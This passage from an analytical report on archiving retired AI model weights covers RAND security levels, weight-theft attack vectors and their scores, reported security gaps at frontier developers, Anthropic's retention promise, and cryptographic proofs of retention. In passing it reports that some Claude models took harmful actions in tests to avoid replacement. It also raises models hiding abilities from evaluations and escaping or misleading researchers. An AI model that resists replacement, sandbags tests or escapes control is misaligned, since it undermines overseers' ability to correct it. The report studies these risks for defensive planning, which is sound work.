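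In the example, the expected harm from the archive ranges from 0.25% of the initial harm, for a well-guarded deposit after two years, to 88%, for a poorly guarded one whose model stays as dangerous as ever. At the low end, some critics' claim that every extra copy is a serious added risk is hard to defend for most models, but whether 0.25% is acceptable depends on what the initial harm is. Many people would accept it in return for decades of research if the model's theft would mainly cost its developer money. It may still be too much for a model that could help start an epidemic, and the danger of such a model is also the least likely to halve each year.

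## RAND's security levels and where the leading developers stand

In the worked example, a poorly guarded library added twenty times as much risk as a well-guarded one. A developer that deposits weights therefore needs a way to specify how well the archive must guard them. RAND's 2024 study provides a widely used scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The scale was still in use in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported how OpenAI and Anthropic measured up to it. A later RAND report extends the approach to "algorithmic insights", the ideas behind a model's design and training. It sets out its own five levels and lists 44 ways to steal these insights.

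### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND used the interviews and published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that remain secret.

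The study sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. The weakest are amateurs, followed by professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. The third class consists of crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders. The top two classes are mainly states. RAND describes a standard state operation as roughly 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and thinks the most capable states can run more than 100 of these annually. A top-priority operation has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, and even the most capable states run only a handful.

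The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The researchers circulated draft scores for comment and held workshops where the experts could argue about them in person. The final scores are rounded judgements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. These six matter most to an archive:

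| Way of getting closer to the weights | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks available updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
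| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The scores assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever defence the attack has to overcome. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft would take several more steps. The 5 for less secure copies combines the chance that an ordinary company has such a copy with the chance that attackers can exploit it, so it doesn't mean that a state would have an 80% chance of stealing weights from any given archive.

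The less secure copies RAND has in mind include deliberate backups as well as forgotten leftovers. Uber, for example, kept backups of user data in a less secure system, which attackers breached. An archive deposit would not be forgotten, but it might lack the funding for proper protection. The archive's existence would also be public, so attackers wouldn't have to search for it.

RAND recommends gathering all copies on a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. It calls this critical because many other protections depend on it. A developer cannot log or restrict the use of a copy it has lost track of. This advice counts against outside archives, since a developer cannot easily monitor another organisation's machines. But RAND sets no maximum number of systems, and an archive could agree to the developer's controls and share its access logs. The study also covers "on-premises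 deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model itself, but not a store that keeps models without running them, so anyone applying the scale to a sealed archive has to adapt it.

The scores also date from 2024, before AI could do much to help with a break-in. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). An attacker who gets into a company's systems still has much to do before taking its weights. But if AI now gives small groups skills that only large ones had in 2024, RAND's scores for the weaker attackers are too low, and a library would need stronger defences against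 them than the table suggests.

### What each level requires

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks that security teams can adapt, and warns that extra effort in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a cleaner from stealing a drive that holds the weights.

SL1 should stop amateurs. The organisation keeps the weights on internal systems, encrypts them as best it can, logs access and requires staff to log in with multi-factor authentication. An ordinary cloud provider's data centre is physically secure enough for this level.

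At SL2, which should stop most professional opportunists, the weights may be stored on servers but not on laptops, and a dedicated system manages the encryption keys. Staff need a physical security key for sensitive work. Guards admit only authorised people to the data centre, and the organisation logs every visitor. It must also keep qualified security staff available at all times and have outsiders review its security. SL2 offers no assurance against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

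SL3 is meant to stop insiders and crime syndicates. Authorised users can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions may need more than one person's approval. The weights are stored on dedicated machines, and staff regularly search the site for intruders and hidden devices. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

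SL4 is meant to defend against states running standard operations, and at this level RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. An organisation at SL4 isolates the storage, bans other devices from the area around it, and uses confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs. It also tests some employees' integrity, vets its investors and maintains four independent layers of security.

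Another SL4 measure is hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which relies on weights being much larger than text. If the hardware let out one gigabyte a day, users could still receive more than 100 million words of answers, but a thief would need 1,400 days, almost four years, to extract Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes. RAND reports a heated debate among experts, some of whom considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hinder legitimate users. In an archive, researchers who only read a model's answers would hardly notice the limit, but those who record its internal activity could soon reach it.

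SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. All copies of the weights except those that serve users stay on a completely isolated network, and rules prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody may enter without supervision. The organisation makes its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it maintains eight independent layers of security. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

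The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Expert opinion therefore gives more support to a deposit agreement that requires SL3 than to one that claims an archive is safe from states because it meets SL4.

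### What changes for an archive

The upper levels are hard for developers to reach because their models have to answer customers online. A sealed archive doesn't serve customers, so it doesn't need measures such as limiting each user's queries or hiding how long the model takes to answer. It also rules out some attacks, such as distillation, because a model that isn't running produces no outputs to copy. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American agencies accuse China-based companies of using distillation.

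Keeping the files offline also makes a large difference in RAND's scores. A standard state operation scores 5 for attacking out-of-date software but only 2 for reaching a network cut off from the internet. The isolation is imperfect because people still plug in devices. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malicious programs over 15 years that used USB devices to get into isolated networks, all with suspected links to states. An archive could check its drives for damage on a machine that has never been online and never leaves the vault.

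Keeping a vault offline does not prevent bribery, which RAND scores at 4 for both crime syndicates and standard state operations. But a vault needs very few keyholders, and it can require two of them to be present whenever it opens. It can also adopt the strictest rules. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity and collaboration, but a vault that opens twice a year involves little of either.

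SL5 forbids any means of recovering a lost encryption key, because an attacker could use the same means. This rule suits an archive badly. A company with other copies could tolerate a lost key, but if the archive had the last surviving copy, losing the key would make the model unrecoverable. An archive that kept a spare key, or split one among several trustees, would be less likely to lose the model but would no longer meet SL5 as RAND wrote it.

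Universities and libraries would struggle most with staff, buildings and suppliers. Even SL2 requires qualified security staff to be available around the clock. At SL3 the archive would need a programme to detect disloyal insiders, a team with experience of sophisticated hacking groups, and expensive mock attacks by elite outsiders. AI companies want the same people, and few libraries could outbid them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers are recruiting from the intelligence services.

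Many people and outside firms usually have access to campus buildings. RAND wants an SL3 organisation to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. The hackers who stole customer data from the American retailer Target got into its network by first breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to it. A university could avoid some of these problems by renting space elsewhere. RAND's SL3 list also includes NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information on outside organisations' systems, and a university that does defence research may already have a site that meets this standard.

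An archive that runs models for researchers loses most of the advantages of being offline and still has a university's difficulties with staff and buildings. It also needs the model's architecture and the software that runs it. The developer may still use parts of both in its current products, so a theft could reveal more than the retired model. RAND's levels for weights do not cover the architecture or software, which are closer to the subject of its later report.

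### Matching the protection to the model

Under tiered protection, an archive sets each model's security level according to its capabilities. RAND suggests that protection could depend on each model's assessed risk, with stricter measures as the default for potentially dangerous models that nobody has assessed. It does not say which models need which level. An archive might keep an early chatbot at SL2 if freely downloadable models had long since overtaken it. It might require SL3 or SL4 for a model withdrawn while still more capable than those models, and refuse one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The exact boundaries depend on capability thresholds.

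Tiers save money because each security level costs much more and takes much more effort than the one below it. An archive that applied one level to every model would either spend heavily on protecting harmless models or guard dangerous ones too lightly.

The resources RAND assigns to attackers help show which security level a model needs. The $10 million budget of a standard state operation is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so stealing a model near the frontier could be much cheaper for a state than training one. A state would have little reason to spend that money stealing a model weaker than those it could download for free. A retired model would have to be exceptional to attract one of the few top-priority operations.

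However, a collection may be more attractive to attackers than any single model in it. Twenty old models from one developer might show how its methods changed over the years. An archive that set the security level for each model separately could therefore leave a valuable collection weakly protected.

Tiers also work only if the archive keeps them separate. If an SL2 model and an SL4 model share servers or administrators, someone who breaks through the SL2 protections may reach both. The archive would need separate storage, accounts and keys for each tier, which would reduce the savings.

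An archive would need to review a model's security level regularly, because the danger the model poses can fall or rise over time. Starting too low is the worse mistake, because the weights may be stolen before the archive can raise the level, while starting too high only wastes money until the archive lowers it. This is a reason to use RAND's strict default for models that nobody has assessed. The default would be expensive for many older models, which developers released before tests for dangerous abilities were common. To avoid that expense, the developer could run such tests before handing over the files, or the archive could compare the model with ones that anyone can download.

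### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Its two sources placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". SL3 should keep out criminals, but stopping states takes SL4 or SL5.

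Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That lack of access makes the rating less certain but does not show that it is too low, because outsiders may miss internal weaknesses as well as defences that a company has good reason to keep secret.

Anthropic's own account independently supports the main finding. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) as "out of scope" for the company's safeguards. Faisal adds that Anthropic judged its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and said that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so this admission covers models that archives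 will soon want.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also makes it unclear whether Anthropic has fully reached SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, and gives a senior member of the research team as an example. If Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" include such people, the company falls short of SL3 by its own description. If the phrase covers only exceptional cases, such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, the two accounts are easier to reconcile.

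Anthropic also learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took any weights. A research archive would face a similar risk, because it would also give outsiders legitimate access to some systems while having to keep them out of others.

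EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the reported ratings describe companies, not individual models. A developer rated SL3 overall might protect its retired weights better than that, in encrypted storage that few employees can reach, or less well, on forgotten servers. The developer would need to assess the security of those weights separately before comparing it with an archive's.

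### How close is SL5?

Developers have had RAND's list since 2024, so the gap is mainly a matter of cost and time. Rosen says the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND thanked in its 2024 study, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to.

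Several efforts aim at SL5, the highest level. In May 2025, Thiergart's *Security* described a task force of about 40 people that hoped to make SL5 possible for American developers within three years. It has since grown to more than 50 participants, including data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme with government participation and warns that AI will strengthen both states and attackers with fewer resources.

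*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version of an SL5 standard, appeared in May 2026. It concentrates on what organisations must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and the development of specialist staff. The standard is written for data centres where developers build frontier models, and it aims partly to preserve productivity. An archive would need far less equipment and could sacrifice far more convenience. It could also design its vault to the standard from the start, whereas a developer has to rebuild around systems already in use. Even so, an archive planned in 2027 would be wise not to promise depositors SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024 and the leading developers have yet to approach.

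### Should developers below SL4 add another copy?

Critics can cite the December reviews to argue that a company unable to protect its own copies from states should not create more. An archive at SL2 would be an easier target than a developer near SL3. The developer might also be a poor judge of whether the archive could withstand an attack by a state, since it has failed to meet that standard itself.

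However, the same reviews imply that an archive adds less risk from state attackers. If a state already has a good chance of stealing the weights from the developer, a second copy in an archive increases its overall chance of success only modestly. The archive would add much more risk from criminals and disloyal employees, whom the developer may be able to stop, because an SL2 archive could put the weights within their reach for the first time. A sensible minimum is therefore for the archive to be at least as secure as the developer against every class of attacker. At present, that means about SL3 for any model that would be dangerous in criminal hands.

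A purpose-built vault might be safer than the systems that already hold the weights. The scores for isolated networks support this, and a vault needs few staff and serves no customers. But even an excellent vault adds a little risk if the developer keeps its own files where they are. The total risk may fall below its level before the deposit, but only if the developer moves its retained weights into the vault and deletes the scattered copies. OpenAI's discovery of an overlooked checkpoint in July 2026 suggests that a thorough search for those copies could be as valuable as the vault.

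Replacing the developer's copies with a single vault has drawbacks. The developer might want a retired model for its own research, and a fire or a lost key could make the model unrecoverable. Two vaults at SL3 or above would address the risk of loss and could still be safer than one vault plus an unknown number of copies on company servers. Researchers would gain little in the short term because they couldn't study the models while the files were sealed, but the models would survive until somebody could run them securely.

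## Anthropic's promise to keep its retired models

A developer can also preserve its models by not deleting them. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic puts to significant internal use from then on, including some that customers never see. It doesn't cover experimental models that saw little use, or the architecture and software needed to run the weights years later.

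Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise. First, in tests, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other way to object took harmful actions to avoid it. The company hopes that retiring models more gently will give future models less reason to do so. Second, some users prefer an old model to its more capable successor. Third, researchers can learn from comparing past models with current ones. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

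The case for archiving doesn't depend on model welfare. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who dismissed model welfare as science fiction but was wholly in favour of archiving weights. Research needs only one intact copy, and keeping one may not do much for welfare anyway. The essay *Model weight preservation* compares it to keeping a person's DNA, which doesn't keep the person alive. If a model's survival depended on the particular machines that had run it, Anthropic would have to keep all of them, at perhaps a million times the cost of storing one file, and thieves would have far more copies to try to steal.

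The evidence on the safety reason for the promise is hard to interpret. Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer Claude models object to retirement much less than older ones. The promise may have contributed to this change, but so may changes in training, and Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

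### One exception, and what other developers have promised

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In February, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* said that paying users could still reach the model on Anthropic's website and that others could apply for API access, which the company would grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character unusually interesting. It made no similar promise for other models because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

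Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven more models retired by the end of November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. The company acknowledges there that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. That would make their weights harder to secure. Opus 3's weights, for example, have to stay on servers that handle user requests, while Anthropic can take the weights of the other seven offline.

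Anthropic's promise appears to be the only one of its kind from a leading developer of closed models. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that it went beyond anything he had seen elsewhere. OpenAI's *Deprecations* guarantees at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster retirement. That may be long enough to finish an experiment, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping the weights. In the OpenAI forum post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to retired weights.

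Others have asked OpenAI for the same assurance about GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article about the campaign, reports that a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group publicly asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October. By then, a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, while one asking for its weights and architecture under a research licence had 472. Most of the public pressure is for continued use of the model, so a developer can expect little credit for only keeping the files.

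*Open Source GPT-4o*, another petition, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. A developer that publishes weights doesn't need to promise to keep them, because people around the world have copies, but the weights are no longer secret. Mowshowitz thinks it would be unreasonable to ask this of Anthropic, whose old weights contain trade secrets.

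### What the promise leaves undone

The main advantage of having the developer keep the weights, rather than an outside archive, is that no additional organization receives a copy. The weights may also have been on other companies' machines, however. Amazon and Google run some Claude services themselves and set their own retirement dates, so a model can remain in service with them after Anthropic has retired it.

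Outside researchers gain nothing from the promise until Anthropic chooses to run a model for them. Storing several terabytes costs only a few hundred dollars a year, but running the model is expensive. According to Mowshowitz, engineers must keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and the company must either hold processors ready or start them up on request, which is slow. He thinks Anthropic should still offer its major old models, with slower service and higher prices if necessary, partly because research needs them. A researcher rerunning an old experiment could usually tolerate an overnight wait, unlike a paying customer.

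Nobody outside Anthropic can check that the retired models' weights still exist. The company could delete a model quietly, or lose it through a fault that staff don't notice until they try to load it years later. The Decoder reports that *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its models to have, repeats the pledge. This makes the pledge more embarrassing to break, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check that the company is keeping it.

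The promise also lasts only as long as the company does. It doesn't cover bankruptcy, when creditors might want to sell the weights and security staff might be leaving. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to having someone else take over the weights if it closes and keep them until they are safe to publish. This would add a new holder only if the company failed. However, the successor would need its vault and staff ready in advance, because a failing company would struggle to arrange a secure transfer.

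### Deleting a dangerous model

Haggstrom agrees that there is a considerable case for keeping models, but he rejects one of the reasons given. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have deployed it. His main objection is that keeping a dangerous model's weights risks theft or escape. This assumes that the danger may be discovered only after release. Developers test for dangerous abilities beforehand, but he considers the tests unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. Since GPT-4, people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after their release. Millions of people might therefore be using a model before anyone learns that it can help build a biological weapon.

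Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in an edition from before its 2026 rewrite, provided for deleting some model weights. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would first look for a stopgap, such as an isolated network used only for those weights, and would delete them if no stopgap was good enough. It expected this to happen rarely. Under the same edition, Anthropic did not aim to stop insiders who had standing access to the systems that process weights, or who could request temporary access. Those insiders are the people best placed to take a stored model, which strengthens Haggstrom's case.

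The retention promise contains no exception for dangerous models. *Model weight preservation* calls Haggstrom's concern "fairly compelling" and says a promise with safety exceptions would be more believable than an absolute one. But an exception could give a company an excuse to destroy an embarrassing model. Requiring an outside reviewer to confirm the danger before any deletion would make that harder.

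A reader who replied to Haggstrom's essay proposed a compromise. The company would move the dangerous weights to a high-security site with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there, and then delete them on a fixed date.

An offline storage site would largely prevent the AI from escaping. Weights in a file can't do anything until somebody runs them, and another AI can't reach a disconnected drive through a network. The risk returns when researchers run the model. They would need to use isolated machines and consider that the model might try to mislead them or persuade them to help it.

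The deletion date reduces the expected harm from theft by less if the danger fades quickly. If the risk of theft is 0.5% a year and the harm halves every year, deleting the weights after two years rather than twenty reduces the expected harm only from about 1% of the initial harm to 0.75%. If the harm never falls, the expected harm drops from 9.5% to 1%. The compromise therefore helps most with the models that Haggstrom worries about most, though only immediate deletion removes the early risk.

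Immediate deletion has weaknesses of its own. It works only if the company finds every copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do in July 2026. The company would probably still have the data and methods to train a similar model. Deletion also destroys the best evidence of why the tests missed the danger, and that evidence could help the company avoid repeating the mistake.

Deleting most retired models would achieve little, because public models eventually match them. GLM-5.2, for example, roughly matches Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Deletion would achieve more for a model that could help start an epidemic and has no public equivalent. Studying such a model offline for a year or two and then deleting it would be easier to defend than storing it for decades, and a company that couldn't isolate its weights properly should delete them at once.

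Outsiders would have to take any deletion on trust, because a company can prove that it still has a copy of a model's weights but not that it has deleted every copy.

### How a public proof of retention would work

One proposal would let anyone check that a company still has a model's weights without seeing them. It uses a "proof of retrievability", an established cryptographic method for checking that a storage provider still has a customer's file.

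The company first registers a fingerprint of the file. It could split a 1.4-terabyte model into about 350 million four-kilobyte blocks and hash each one. It would then combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until one short number remained. Changing any block would change this number, which the company publishes when it archives the model.

Each round of checks needs a new challenge, because the company could publish the same fingerprint again even after deleting the file. A source of random numbers that the company can't predict or control, such as a public lottery draw, selects some of the file's blocks. The company must then show before a deadline that it has them.

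The company could prove that it has the selected blocks by publishing them along with the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the registered fingerprint. But this would release a small piece of the weights in every round. With a zero-knowledge proof, which is a short piece of data, the company could convince a checker that it has blocks matching the fingerprint without revealing anything else.

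A few hundred random checks are enough to detect substantial damage. If 1% of the blocks are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on an intact block. The chance that 460 checks all miss the damage is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%, so they detect it with about 99% probability. For this level of damage, 460 checks are enough for a file of any size.

Smaller losses are harder to detect. If only one block in 10,000 is missing, 460 checks have less than a 5% chance of detecting the loss. The usual remedy is to add spare blocks before registering the file. These can replace any small fraction of the file that goes missing, including losses too small for the checks to detect reliably.

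The main weakness is that a company could register a file of zeros, store it unchanged and pass every check. To prevent this, an outside auditor would have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model. An auditor with access to the company's systems could do this when the model is released, or could later run the stored file on old prompts and compare its answers with recorded ones. Registering on the day of release would help, because the company would have less reason to substitute a fake while it was still selling the real model.

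A company might also pass the checks with an encrypted file whose key it had lost. The proofs don't show how many copies exist or how well the company guards them, and they don't stop it from deleting every copy the day after a successful check. For files kept offline, somebody would have to take each challenge into the vault and bring the answer out. Checking only twice a year would mean opening the vault less often, but a deletion could go unnoticed for up to six months.

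### Whether a proof is safer than escrow

The proposal calls the method "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copies. The method is usually safer against theft, but not always. If a developer moved its only copy to a better-guarded escrow, the risk of theft would fall, whereas a proof would leave the weights in the less secure location.

Escrow protects better against accidental loss because a second holder can replace a missing file, while a proof can only show that it is missing. Regular proofs would still encourage the developer to look after its file, and a developer with several backups could use a failed check as a warning to restore one, though all the backups would depend on the same company.

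Neither arrangement gives researchers immediate access. An escrow would give them access once its conditions were met. A proof of retention shows them that the model still exists, but they would still need the developer's permission to use it. An escrow could also publish proofs of retention for its own copy, so that depositors and researchers could check that it still had the model.

### Proving which model gave an answer

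If a developer ran a retired model for researchers, the researchers would want to know that it was the original. The developer might substitute a cheaper or less embarrassing version, or load the wrong file by mistake. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that could detect either without revealing the weights. It uses zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

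The system first converts the model into a "circuit", a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the model as usual and records the input, the output and a hash of the weights. The developer then uses this record and the secret weights to compute a proof that weights with that hash produce that output from that input. Anyone with the checking key can confirm the proof, though it reveals the model's general type of architecture.

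The developer can send the answer immediately and compute the proof later, which makes spot checks possible. Researchers could challenge answers at random, or only those that look suspicious. If a developer used the wrong model for one answer in ten and couldn't produce valid proofs for those answers, 44 random challenges would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

Such proofs would also help detect a worthless file. While a model was in public use, its developer could register a hash of the weights and prove that some of the model's public answers came from those weights. If the proofs of retention used the same hash, a file of zeros would fail. The developer would have to plan for this from the start, because South and colleagues' system rounds some of the model's numbers, and the rounded weights might not have the same hash as the stored file. The rounding also means a proof confirms an answer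 only within a margin of error.

The main obstacle for large models is the computation required. South and colleagues report that making a proof takes a lot of computation compared with running the model, and a language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 proofs, though many computers could work on them at once. The system handled small networks easily, and for one that classifies handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. But the language models they tested were small ones designed to replicate GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3 has more than 1,800 times as many, and the 2024 experiments don't establish how much computation a proof would take at that scale. A developer could more realistically prove a few short answers from an early model than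 a full benchmark run on a recent one.

Even if proofs took little compute, they would suit only some experiments. They could confirm that a retired model gave the answers reported for it, which is enough to repeat a study based on questions and answers. But researchers who want to measure or change what happens inside the model need to run their own code on the weights.

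## Working where the weights are: remote research environments

A remote research environment is a controlled system that runs researchers' code where the weights are stored and lets only checked results leave. It requires an extra copy of the weights only if an outside operator, such as a university, runs it, and adding researchers doesn't require more copies.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, recommend interfaces that support more kinds of research through reversible access. An archive can revoke access by closing a researcher's account, whereas Meta could not recall the LLaMA files it had sent out.

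### One experiment from request to result

Suppose a researcher wants to rerun a published experiment on whether a retired model represents true and false statements differently. This hypothetical model has 80 layers, and after each one it represents every token as a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. The original study used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the statement as true.

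The researcher applies to the archive, naming the paper, the model, the team and the files they expect to take away. The archive checks each team member's identity, has them sign a contract and approves only the access the experiment needs. It then opens an account that requires a physical security key and expires on a fixed date.

The researcher writes the code at home and tests it on a small open-weight model that accepts the same commands. When the code works, they submit it. The archive scans it for anything suspicious and runs it in a sandbox with no internet connection, so the code can't send data out by itself.

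Before a researcher's job starts, the archive recomputes the hash of the weights and compares it with the one the developer published. The model then runs in one program and the researcher's code in another. The code can request only a few operations, such as returning the activations at layer 40, and has no permission to open the weight files.

The code feeds the model 2,000 statements and records the activations for the last token of each, about 33 megabytes of data. It trains the probe on 1,500 statements and tests it on the other 500. Then it adds the probe's coefficients to the activations while the model answers questions, to see whether the answers change. This alters the model's calculations but not its stored weights. For an experiment that does change the weights, the archive would supply a temporary copy and delete it afterwards.

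The researcher asks to export a table of accuracy scores and the probe, which is only 33 kilobytes. The recorded activations stay behind. A reviewer checks that the files match the application and rounds off any digits the experiment doesn't need, because a dishonest researcher could hide other data in them. The archive releases the files, keeps a log of the session and closes the account.

The most dangerous step is running an outsider's code beside the weights, since a flaw in the sandbox could let the code reach them. The procedure is also slow because every bug means another submission, and the researcher can't browse the raw activations at home for unexpected patterns. These limits hinder exploratory work more than replication, because someone repeating an experiment already knows which results to collect.

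### How much access an experiment needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels for outsiders who test models. Each level pairs a type of model access with an amount of information about how the developer built and tested the model.

- AL1 is "black-box" access with minimal information. Evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may also get a version without safety training.
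- AL2 is "grey-box" access with substantial information. Evaluators can also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and can fine-tune it on their own data.
- AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can view and change activations, and can see gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result.

Repeating a question-and-answer study usually requires only AL1. The probe experiment needs white-box access because it changes activations, but it could be run without much of the information that comes with AL3.

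Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can likely mitigate the security risks. They suggest interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, visits to the developer's site. Other industries already use similar safeguards when they admit auditors and inspectors. They are most confident about AL2, which they consider clearly feasible. They report that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so their optimism about AL3 rests more on analogy with other industries than on experience. They also note that evaluators need access to a model after its successor appears to replicate earlier results, which is the main scientific argument for an archive.

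A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined the risks of each kind of access in more detail. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and separate consultations, which involved 39 experts in total. Some of the experts came from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The resulting matrix covers seven categories of risk, plus "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome. These are its ratings for three kinds of access:

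| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak (getting round the model's safeguards) | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
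| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts its authorisation) | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that a vetted researcher is likely to attempt one. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge some of the threats are hypothetical. They also had evaluators of current closed models in mind, not people studying retired ones.

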